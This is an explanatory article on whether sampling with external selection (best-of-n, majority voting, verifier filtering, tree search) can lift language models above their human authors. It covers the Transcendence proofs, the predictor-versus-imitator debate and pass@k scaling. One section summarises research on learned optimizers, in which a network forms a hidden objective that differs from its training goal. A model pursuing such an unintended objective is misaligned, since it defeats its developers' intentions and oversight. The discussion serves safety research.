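# Sampling with external selection: can it take language models past their human authors without an optimizer inside?

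## What caps a model trained to predict human text?

Sampling with external selection is a way to get better work from a language model without changing the model. Someone draws several outputs for the same task, and a procedure outside the model (a vote, a proof checker, a search program, a human reader) chooses among them. A model that has learned only to predict human writing tends to write about as well as the humans did. AI safety researchers are interested in external selection because of this limit, and because they fear that a model able to go beyond that level by itself would have to contain a powerful search process that nobody designed. If outside selection supplied the extra quality, the model might not need such a process.

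### Prediction, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training runs the network over an enormous body of existing text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a token is one bit if the network gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the network gave it one in a thousand. A predictor is a network that has learned in this way from text or game moves produced by others. A base model is a predictor that has not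 been trained further on rewards or selected outputs.

The network only assigns probabilities. To generate text, a program uses sampling: it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again, and repeats. A setting called temperature, written τ, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The program replaces each probability pᵢ with pᵢ^(1/τ), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If a chess predictor gives three candidate moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, these stay the same at τ = 1, and we can call the draws ordinary samples. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely move approaches 100 per cent.

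### Why ordinary samples are no better than the authors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a short proof that ordinary samples cannot beat the best of the people who produced the data. Let there be k authors. Author i answers a question x with answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x), and each item of training data comes from an author picked uniformly at random. The predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy is then the plain average of the authors,

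f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

Let r(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, and R(f) the expected quality of answers drawn from f. Expected quality is linear in the probabilities, so R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ). An average never exceeds its largest term, so at least one author does at least as well as the predictor. The proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit anything, so more data or a larger network only brings the samples closer to the average.

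Two of the proof's assumptions matter in practice. It assumes that every author faces the same questions equally often, but lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so the average over those who write on a topic leans towards those who know it. Zhang and colleagues note that the result may fail with such weighting. The context also carries information about who is writing. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a chess model whose internal states let a simple classifier distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, considerably better than an untrained network's states do. The model had learned to estimate skill because the estimate helps in predicting the next character. An ordinary sample therefore resembles the work of the average author of text similar to the context, and a prompt that looks like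 expert work will tend to draw a more expert continuation.

### Three author ceilings

A predictor's author ceiling is the level of competence that its ordinary samples inherit from the people who produced its data. The term is ambiguous because it can refer to the typical author, the best author, or all the authors pooled. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks, called ChessFormers, on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players up to a chosen rating. The networks received no board, rules or ratings. For the network whose data stopped at a rating of 1000, the typical author is a player rated below 1000 and the best author is a player rated 1000. The pooled level is the play one could get by somehow combining what each author knows, which the players' ratings don't measure.

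A model's cap can lie well above its best human author. Chess networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500 against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, when the temperature was set to 0.001 so that they nearly always chose the most likely move. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best of them. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gains as an implicit majority vote in which the players' separate blunders cancel out, but they add that this is not evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised.

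*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between the ceilings in an experiment with fictional facts. Each simulated author knew a set fraction of the facts and was wrong, independently of the others, about the rest. When 100 authors each knew only a fifth of the facts, a network trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly if it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual authors, which is consistent with the proof.

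Voting is only one way to pool what authors know. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each author wrote mostly about what they knew, and the network did well by following the authors who wrote most about a topic. In a harder experiment, each test question required combining two facts that no single author knew together. The network got 34 per cent of these questions right, against 20 per cent for a crude shortcut based on which names occur together, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. The pooled ceiling therefore depends on how much combining counts as pooling. Abreu and colleagues also concede that their framework leaves out the discovery of skills that no author had.

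### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

All of this concerns what comes out of a predictor. How capable the predictor itself must become is another matter, and here a tempting inference goes wrong: the internet is the work of humans, so a network trained on it must level off at human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, set out to refute it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models; Eliezer Yudkowsky is a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI.)

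Yudkowsky's central point is that predicting a text can demand more than producing it did. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the phrase it came from. A hash is a scrambled string that anyone can quickly compute from a phrase but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The page's author started with the phrases, but a model predicting the page from left to right is given each hash first and would have to reverse it to give the phrase high probability. The same is true of more ordinary text. Researchers observe their results before writing them up, but the model has to predict them. An essayist may spend days on a paragraph, while the network gets one pass through its layers per token. Predicting a person's next mistake takes a good model of that person, which the person doesn't need in order to make it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone's errors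 correctly without being equally prone to error herself. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human, and infers that it would be surprising if networks trained on it came to think as humans do.

Some experimental evidence supports treating prediction and writing as separate skills. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. The people were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Even a very small model beat every participant, and several hours of practice did not help people much. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who had to guess odd fragments of words, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Still, the small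 models of that time wrote noticeably worse prose than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky and agreed that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he said the loss function doesn't settle whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict what a human would say, or the human reasoning it reproduces when it predicts. One can ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, or have it predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, then part of the model's ability comes from reproducing useful human steps, which help the model for the same reason they help people. Christiano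 expected AI to transform the world well before models reached the limit where copying these steps is useless, so he considered the question empirical.

He also doubted that "harder" means much here. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move beforehand, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games is unremarkable. We learn little about a system that does a task moderately well from how hard it is to do the task perfectly.

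Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, took a similar objection further the next day. He accepts that next-token prediction is not capped at human intelligence, but rejects the reasoning from there to Yudkowsky's closing claims. In his view, human brains also predict their inputs, and that task has no upper limit either; physicists who detect a new particle are predicting the readings of a very complicated instrument. The two tasks are therefore equally hard in the abstract, and humans and GPTs differ in what data they receive, how they are built and what resources they have. A predictor with limited resources will use them where they most improve its predictions. It may well predict a person's systematic errors by running something like the process that caused them, and it will probably not try to predict the random ones.

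In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, defenders narrowed the claim to one about incentives. A network at the human level of ability can still lower its loss by improving, so training still pushes it to improve. Kulveit's objection does not undermine this claim, which is enough to refute the inference that training to predict human text caps a model at human ability. The claim does not establish that any actual network gets far past the human level, or that it gets there by unhuman means. Another reviewer remarked that by 2024 the question of a GPT trained purely on human text had become academic, because developers were adding synthetic data and training on human ratings.

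### What a predictor computes and what its samples show

The proof and Yudkowsky's argument are compatible because they are about different things. The proof bounds the quality of ordinary samples, while the argument concerns the computation a network needs to assign probabilities accurately. A network that perfectly predicted a weak player's every blunder would still blunder when sampled.

The chess network Maia-2 can contain the information needed for a better move while predicting a worse one. It is trained to predict the move that a human of a given rating would make, mistakes included. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's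 internal states. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns internal states into moves. For players rated below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on positions held out from the training.

The experiment did not show that Maia-2 contains a generally stronger player, because Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on other concepts. Maia-2 also already makes the recovered moves at its highest setting, so they show that a predictor can perform below the level of its better authors, but not that it can exceed them. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

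A model might exceed its best human author if the prompt asks it to. Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post debated this possibility for a GPT trained only on human chess games. One commenter, titotal, expected it to spend its effort on the psychology of top players and to lose badly to an engine built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that game records often name the winner before the moves, so a good enough predictor could play White at a superhuman level if the prompt said that White wins. titotal did not rule out a win over the best human, but said this would still be pattern matching on human games. Shlomi's proposal is sound for an ideal predictor that has learned which moves lead to victory, but how close a real network comes to that is unknown.

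### The worry about a search inside, and the alternative

If a network did produce superhuman work in its ordinary samples, something in its weights would have to find that work. One candidate is an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition concerns internal structure, good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for those with low loss. When training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network is called a learned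 optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a network might carry out powerful optimization its programmers never intended, and that its objective might differ from the one they trained it on. They imagine a program that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or red things, and nobody can tell which without testing it in mazes where the doors are another color.

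The worry is that a network that outdid every human author by itself might need a superhuman search inside it, directed at an objective nobody chose. But a large enough stock of learned rules of thumb could conceivably do the same work without any search, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves said that the conditions under which learned optimizers arise are very poorly understood.

The alternative is to leave the network as a source of proposals and put the choosing elsewhere. A predictor of club players' moves can suggest ten moves while a chess engine picks the best of them, and the resulting play may be stronger than any of the club players although the predictor is the same as before. This is external selection, and whatever does the choosing is the selector. Four methods make up most of its practice:

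- Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs, scores each one and keeps the output with the highest score.
- Self-consistency draws several worked solutions and keeps the final answer that occurs most often.
- Verifier filtering passes each output to a checker, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, and discards whatever the checker rejects.
- Expert iteration samples or searches, selects the best results, trains the network on them and then repeats the cycle.

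Best-of-n, self-consistency and filtering leave the network's weights unchanged, but expert iteration updates them, so the resulting network no longer predicts human authors alone.

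## How much does taking the best of many samples gain?

The gain from best-of-n sampling is easy to calculate if the n outputs are independent draws for the same prompt and the selector always scores the better output higher. The result is the most that best-of-n can gain from a given network.

### Where the best of n samples stands

An output's quantile is the share of the network's ordinary samples that are worse than it. A single sample lies at quantile 1/2 on average, and the best of n lies at n/(n+1). If one more sample is drawn, each of the n+1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the earlier winner beats the new sample with probability n/(n+1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, call this probability the win rate. The best of 9 samples is at the 90th percentile on average, and the best of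 99 is at the 99th.

The gain in quality depends on how much the outputs differ, which a quantile doesn't measure. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 samples is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the network writes nearly the same thing every time, the standard deviation is small and taking the best sample gains little.

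Many tasks have only right and wrong answers. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is right is 1−(1−p)^n. A solution that turns up once in a hundred samples has an even chance of appearing within 69 samples and a 95 per cent chance within about 300.

A predictor can overtake its best author when a selector picks the best of many samples. Suppose ten authors contributed equally to the training data, and on some problem one of them succeeds half the time while the others always fail. An ideal predictor's ordinary samples are right 5 per cent of the time, the average of the ten. With 14 samples, the chance that at least one is right rises to 51 per cent, slightly more than the best author's chance in one attempt. But the same author with 14 attempts and the same selector would almost certainly succeed, so the predictor's advantage comes from the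 extra attempts and not from any additional knowledge.

Selection also changes the distribution of the outputs that reach the user. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the network produces output y with probability π₀(y), and the network plus selector produces it with probability π(y), the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile q by n·q^(n−1), because the other n−1 samples must all rank below it. The average logarithm of the winner's quantile is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

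log n − (n−1)/n,

with natural logarithms. This is an upper bound. The derivation treats outputs as a continuum in which no two samples ever tie, but a real network can draw the same output twice, and then the shift is smaller. Gui and colleagues also compared best-of-n with every other way of reweighting the same outputs. For a given divergence, none of them has a win rate more than one percentage point higher.

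Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's ratings, is meant to reweight a model's outputs in a similar way. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) studies a softened best-of-n that picks one of the samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen. As n grows, its outputs approach the distribution that this training is meant to produce.

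### Bits of selection

Another way to describe the strength of selection is in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates searched for each one kept. Keeping one sample in 1,000 gives about 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of samples needed, so 20 bits take about a million samples and 30 bits about a billion.

Drawing only from the top thousandth of what the network can write would give a KL divergence of 10 bits. Taking the best of 1,000 samples gives about 8.5 bits, because the best sample does not always fall in that top thousandth.

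Ten bits is not much compared with the number of choices in a long text. Over the whole output, a thousand samples can make up for only about one token that the network gave a one-in-a-thousand probability, or ten places where it has an even chance of going wrong.

### Selecting steps instead of whole outputs

Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the network gets each step right one time in ten, regardless of the earlier steps. A whole solution is right with probability 0.1^20, or once in 10^20 samples. A program that drew a billion solutions a second would need about 3,000 years to find one.

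A checker could instead judge each step as soon as the network writes it. The program would redraw each step until the checker accepts it, which takes ten draws on average, and then move on to the next. It would reach the end after about 200 draws. Each draw is a single step, so the network would write only as much text as ten full solutions contain.

Both procedures perform the same 66 bits of selection. The checker of whole outputs has to supply them all at once, at a cost of 2^66 samples, while the checker of steps supplies 3.3 bits twenty times over. With k steps that are each right with probability p, the expected number of draws is (1/p)^k in one case and k/p in the other. A checker that can tell right from wrong only after every few steps lies in between:

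| Steps between verdicts | Chance that a block of steps is right | Expected number of blocks drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^10 | 20 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 200 |

The example simplifies real work. A proof can take several routes, and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes, so the chance of a whole solution is higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. Still, the same calculation is useful for rough estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, applies it in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) to a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. It finds that an even chance of solving the problem takes 709 samples. Selecting step by step would take about 20 draws.

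Tree search is a more flexible way to select steps. The program keeps several partial solutions, samples continuations of each from the network, scores them, and extends the most promising. If a branch fails, the program goes back to an earlier one.

Selecting steps requires a much better checker than selecting whole outputs, because it has to judge unfinished work instead of just recognizing a finished solution, and a step counts as right only if it leads towards a solution. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that each line follows from the lines before it, but a proof can go on for pages in valid steps without getting closer to its goal. A test suite usually cannot run half a program. In chess, a checker that never misjudged a position would be enough for perfect play without a predictor, because one could have it rate the result of every legal move and play the highest-rated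 one. Selecting steps therefore saves samples partly because the checker supplies the skill, and the checker also has twenty chances to make a mistake.

Step-level selection can also combine what different authors know. If a different tenth of the authors knows each of the 20 steps, no single author is likely to write the whole solution, but a search can build it by using a checker to select correct steps from the network's imitations of all of them. Sampling whole solutions would have to produce the same combination by luck. The step-level search could do as well as all the authors together, and perhaps better if the combination is itself a discovery.

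### Repeated sampling in practice

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how far repeated sampling of whole outputs goes on five sets of problems:

- grade-school word problems (GSM8K);
- harder mathematics problems (MATH);
- mathematics problems to prove in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH);
- competitive programming problems (CodeContests);
- real faults in software from the website GitHub (SWE-bench Lite).

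They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem, or 250 for the software faults, and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If C of a problem's N samples are correct, the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include no correct one is (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). They subtracted this chance from one and averaged the result over the problems to estimate pass@k for any k up to N.

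Taking more samples helped in almost every case. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. About a ninth of the problems had unreliable tests, but leaving them out gave similar results. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent with 10,000 samples. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more SWE-bench problems than one attempt by GPT-4o, at under a third of the price.

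These figures assume that someone can pick out the right sample. Tests checked the programs and Lean checked the formal proofs, but for GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues compared final answers with an answer key, which a user with a new problem would not have. Comparing final answers also counts lucky guesses as correct. The researchers read 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and found sound reasoning in over 90 per cent, so luck explains little of that result. They did not check the reasoning of Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose score on MATH rose from 0.27 to 57 per cent. Guessing may account for some of that rise, because many MATH answers are short numbers.

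### Why the gains slow down

In many of these experiments, each tenfold increase in samples added a similar number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b to the curves, but the fit was poor for some models on the Lean problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed this slow growth to differences in difficulty between problems. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. But p varies between problems, and after many samples a few very hard ones determine how fast the total improves. The share of unsolved problems falls like k^(−b) if the number of problems with success rates close to p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild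 conditions, this is the only way to get such a curve.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, one problem in 100 is still unsolved after 99 samples. Applying the formula for a single problem to the average success rate of one half would instead give an unsolved share of 1 in 2^99. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this shortcut always overstates pass@k when problems differ in difficulty, and that pass@k levels off at the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

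For the same reason, we can learn little about a long experiment from a short one. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that the common method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, predicts poorly. Its data points all come from the same samples, and the early part of a curve can follow a different law from the later part. They instead assumed that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and proposed using most of the samples on the hardest problems. This gave better forecasts in their tests.

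But such a forecast depends on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited problems. In one of their examples, two distributions of problem difficulty give identical results at 64 samples per problem, but beyond that the failure rate falls exponentially for one and only as 1/(k+1) for the other. In their reanalysis of the 2024 data, the results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH from 16 samples per problem were compatible with failure rates at 1,000 samples that differed by a factor of more than 2,600.

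Direct measurements on harder problems show the curve flattening. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, whose answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions that nobody could guess. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on its 290 main problems 32 times:

| Runs | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
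| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

The first doubling of the number of runs raised the share of problems GPT-5 had solved at least once by 5.4 percentage points, but the last raised it by only 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that the share would level off below 50 per cent. To check this, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed. Including all recorded runs of other models raised the share to 57 per cent. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while GPT-5 solved one such problem in its 32 runs.

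Some of the unsolved problems may have been faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But most of the plateau seems to have been due to GPT-5's own limits. Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 reached 87 per cent accuracy on the corrected main problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two problem sets are not identical, but judging by GPT-5's curve, no plausible number of extra samples would have brought it to 87 per cent.

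Repeated sampling still finds rare successes on problems near the limit of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38 per cent of the 48 problems in the hardest tier at least once in ten runs, the same share that the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro solved in its evaluation. One of the ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

### Solutions too rare to sample

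Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will eventually write every solution if sampled repeatedly. But the probability of a solution may be far too small for this to be useful. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 100-token solution about once in 10^470 attempts.

A budget of n samples reliably finds only solutions whose probability is well above 1/n. Singh and Singh found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 53 of 140 CodeContests problems at least once in 10,000 samples. The Pythia models solved none, perhaps because they had seen less code in training. Nobody can tell from such results whether the probability of solving the unsolved problems is zero or just very small, but the difference doesn't matter to someone with only 10,000 samples.

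Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) express this limit as a ratio in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They divide each output's desired probability by the probability the network gives it, averaged over the desired distribution. If the aim is one particular output that the network produces with probability p, the ratio is 1/p, which is also the expected number of draws needed to get it. They prove that with an imperfect selector, no selection method can avoid a worst-case loss that grows with this ratio. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge outputs by win rate instead and find that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, but n has to be very large if the network rarely produces good outputs.

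A strict checker doesn't remove the limit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 to prove or disprove, with up to $300 to spend on each conjecture, and used Lean to check the results. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, settled 3 per cent of them. The test had a fixed budget and didn't measure repeated sampling alone, but Lean would have accepted a correct formal proof for any of the unsettled conjectures.

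Improving the network can therefore gain far more than adding samples. In the 20-step example, doubling the number of samples doubles the small chance of finding a solution. Doubling the chance of getting each step right, from one in ten to one in five, makes each sample about a million times as likely to be a complete solution.

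## Can a vote among samples beat every author?

Best-of-n needs a selector that can score outputs, and for many questions nobody has one. Self-consistency instead picks the most common answer among the samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for questions with a short final answer, such as arithmetic word problems.

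### How self-consistency works

A prompt with a few worked examples gets the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A program then samples many solutions to the same question and returns the most common final answer. If 17 of 40 solutions give the answer 18, nine give 26 and the rest give other numbers, the program returns 18.

The program picks the most common answer, so it never has to recognize a correct solution. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.4 per cent with equal votes and 74.1 per cent when the researchers weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length. The model gave its solutions nearly the same probability, whether they were right or wrong.

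These scores came from Google's PaLM-540B, with 40 samples per question. The same model got 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding, which writes one solution by always taking the most likely next token. An earlier system had reached 55 per cent with a GPT-3 model trained on such problems and an equally large second network trained to verify the solutions. Voting added 18 points to PaLM's score without any extra training. It raised the score of UL2-20B, a much weaker model, only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent.

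Voting requires answers that a program can compare. A program can check whether two numbers are equal, but two correct proofs will rarely have the same wording. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's samples give the right answer, and six wrong answers get 10 per cent each. A single sample is usually wrong. But the right answer is four times as common as any wrong one, so it wins a vote of 40 samples about 99 per cent of the time.

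Now suppose the right answer still gets 40 per cent, but one popular error gets 45 per cent. The vote then does worse than a single sample, and more samples make the wrong result more certain:

| Samples | Accuracy with scattered errors | Accuracy with one popular error | Average if half the questions are of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 99% | 37% | 68% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29% | 65% |
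| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% | 52% |

Even when the popular error wins the vote, the 40 samples almost certainly include the right answer, so a selector that could recognize it would choose correctly.

The outcome depends on the gap Δ between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. According to a theorem in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), a vote is right with probability at least 1−δ if Δ is positive and the number of samples is at least

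2·log(1/δ)/Δ².

For a 95 per cent chance of success, this comes to 67 samples if the gap is 30 percentage points and about 2,400 if it is 5 points. If the gap is zero or negative, the vote will probably fail.

The last column of the table rises and then falls. The vote soon gets the questions with scattered errors right, and after that more samples only lower accuracy on the others. Real models can behave the same way. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which the accuracy of majority voting rose and then fell as they drew more samples.

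On hard questions, a model's samples often agree on a wrong answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Compared with a single sample, a vote among 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. The count of harmed questions overstates the harm from voting, since it includes questions that the models would probably have got wrong anyway.

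Bahuguna tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six gave it, and otherwise took a vote of 64. The rule did little to avoid the harm, because its accuracy was almost the same as that of always taking a vote of 64. Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time on the questions where its samples agreed most, and Llama's only 28.6 per cent.

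### A vote among the authors

An ideal predictor gives each answer a probability equal to the average of the authors' probabilities of giving it. If each author is consistent in how they answer a question, this average is the share of authors who favor the answer. At a temperature near zero, the predictor nearly always gives the answer with the largest share, so a single output is nearly always the winner of a vote among the authors. The most common answer among many ordinary samples is an estimate of the same winner.

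The second main theorem in *Transcendence* is based on a vote among samples. Zhang and colleagues say transcendence occurs when a predictor f̂ has higher expected quality than every author fᵢ, or R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ). Ordinary samples cannot achieve this, but samples at a low enough temperature can, if and only if a predictor that always gives its most likely answer does better than the best author. As the temperature falls towards zero, the outputs approach that predictor's answers, and their expected quality approaches its quality.

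Whether the condition holds depends on how the authors' errors are distributed. Two authors might each give the right answer 40 per cent of the time, with the first otherwise answering X and the second Y. The average is then 40 per cent for the right answer and 30 per cent for each wrong one, so a predictor that gives the most likely answer is always right, although both authors are usually wrong. If both authors answered X when wrong, the average would be 40 per cent for the right answer and 60 per cent for X, and the same predictor would always be wrong.

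Zhang and colleagues prove that a single author is enough if the author's only errors are random slips. They also prove that the condition holds for specialists who are perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 30 possible answers, for example, the right answer gets 13 per cent of the vote, 10 from the specialist who knows it and 3 from lucky guesses, while every other answer gets 3 per cent. But if two of the other nine specialists shared a mistaken belief instead of guessing, their answer would get about 22 per cent and win.

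### Why some chess networks beat their players

The ChessFormer experiments tested the theorem at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and rated each network on 300 games against Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 surpassed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theorem requires.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of the positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move by the network capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this estimate by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits their view that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder. The network was still not a strong player, as its moves matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent.

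The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its best players at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Better players would then mostly make the same mistakes as each other. As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety at higher rating caps. This evidence is weak, because it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur.

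### Sharpening solutions instead of answers

A chess move is itself the answer, so choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a vote. A mathematics answer may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, can differ from a vote. It follows one line of reasoning, while self-consistency samples many and picks the most common final answer. PaLM scored 56.5 per cent on GSM8K with greedy decoding, the limit of low temperature, and voting on final answers added another 18 points.

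Power sampling, a method of drawing better solutions without further training, can make a vote among samples choose the wrong answer, as Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) explain in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. The method raises the probability of each whole solution to a power α and rescales, which makes the most likely solutions even more likely. Suppose three different solutions lead to the right answer, each with probability 10 per cent, and one solution with probability 15 per cent leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 55 per cent is spread over thousands of rare solutions with various other wrong answers. The right answer wins a vote by 30 per cent to 15. With α = 4, the rare solutions practically disappear, and the right answer's share rises to 37 per cent while the wrong answer's rises to 63. A single sample is now more likely to be right, but a vote will choose the wrong answer.

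Yang and colleagues tested this with eight samples per problem, three small models and three sets of problems in programming, mathematics and physics. Setting α to 4 lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations. In the worst case, an Nvidia model's score on olympiad-level mathematics fell from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, below the 21.5 per cent it got from a single sample. The researchers reweighted the same eight solutions instead of drawing new ones, and one very likely solution can then outweigh the other seven. A gentler scheme, which weights solutions by their rank, avoided the large losses and changed scores by between −1.0 and +1.5 points compared with equal votes.

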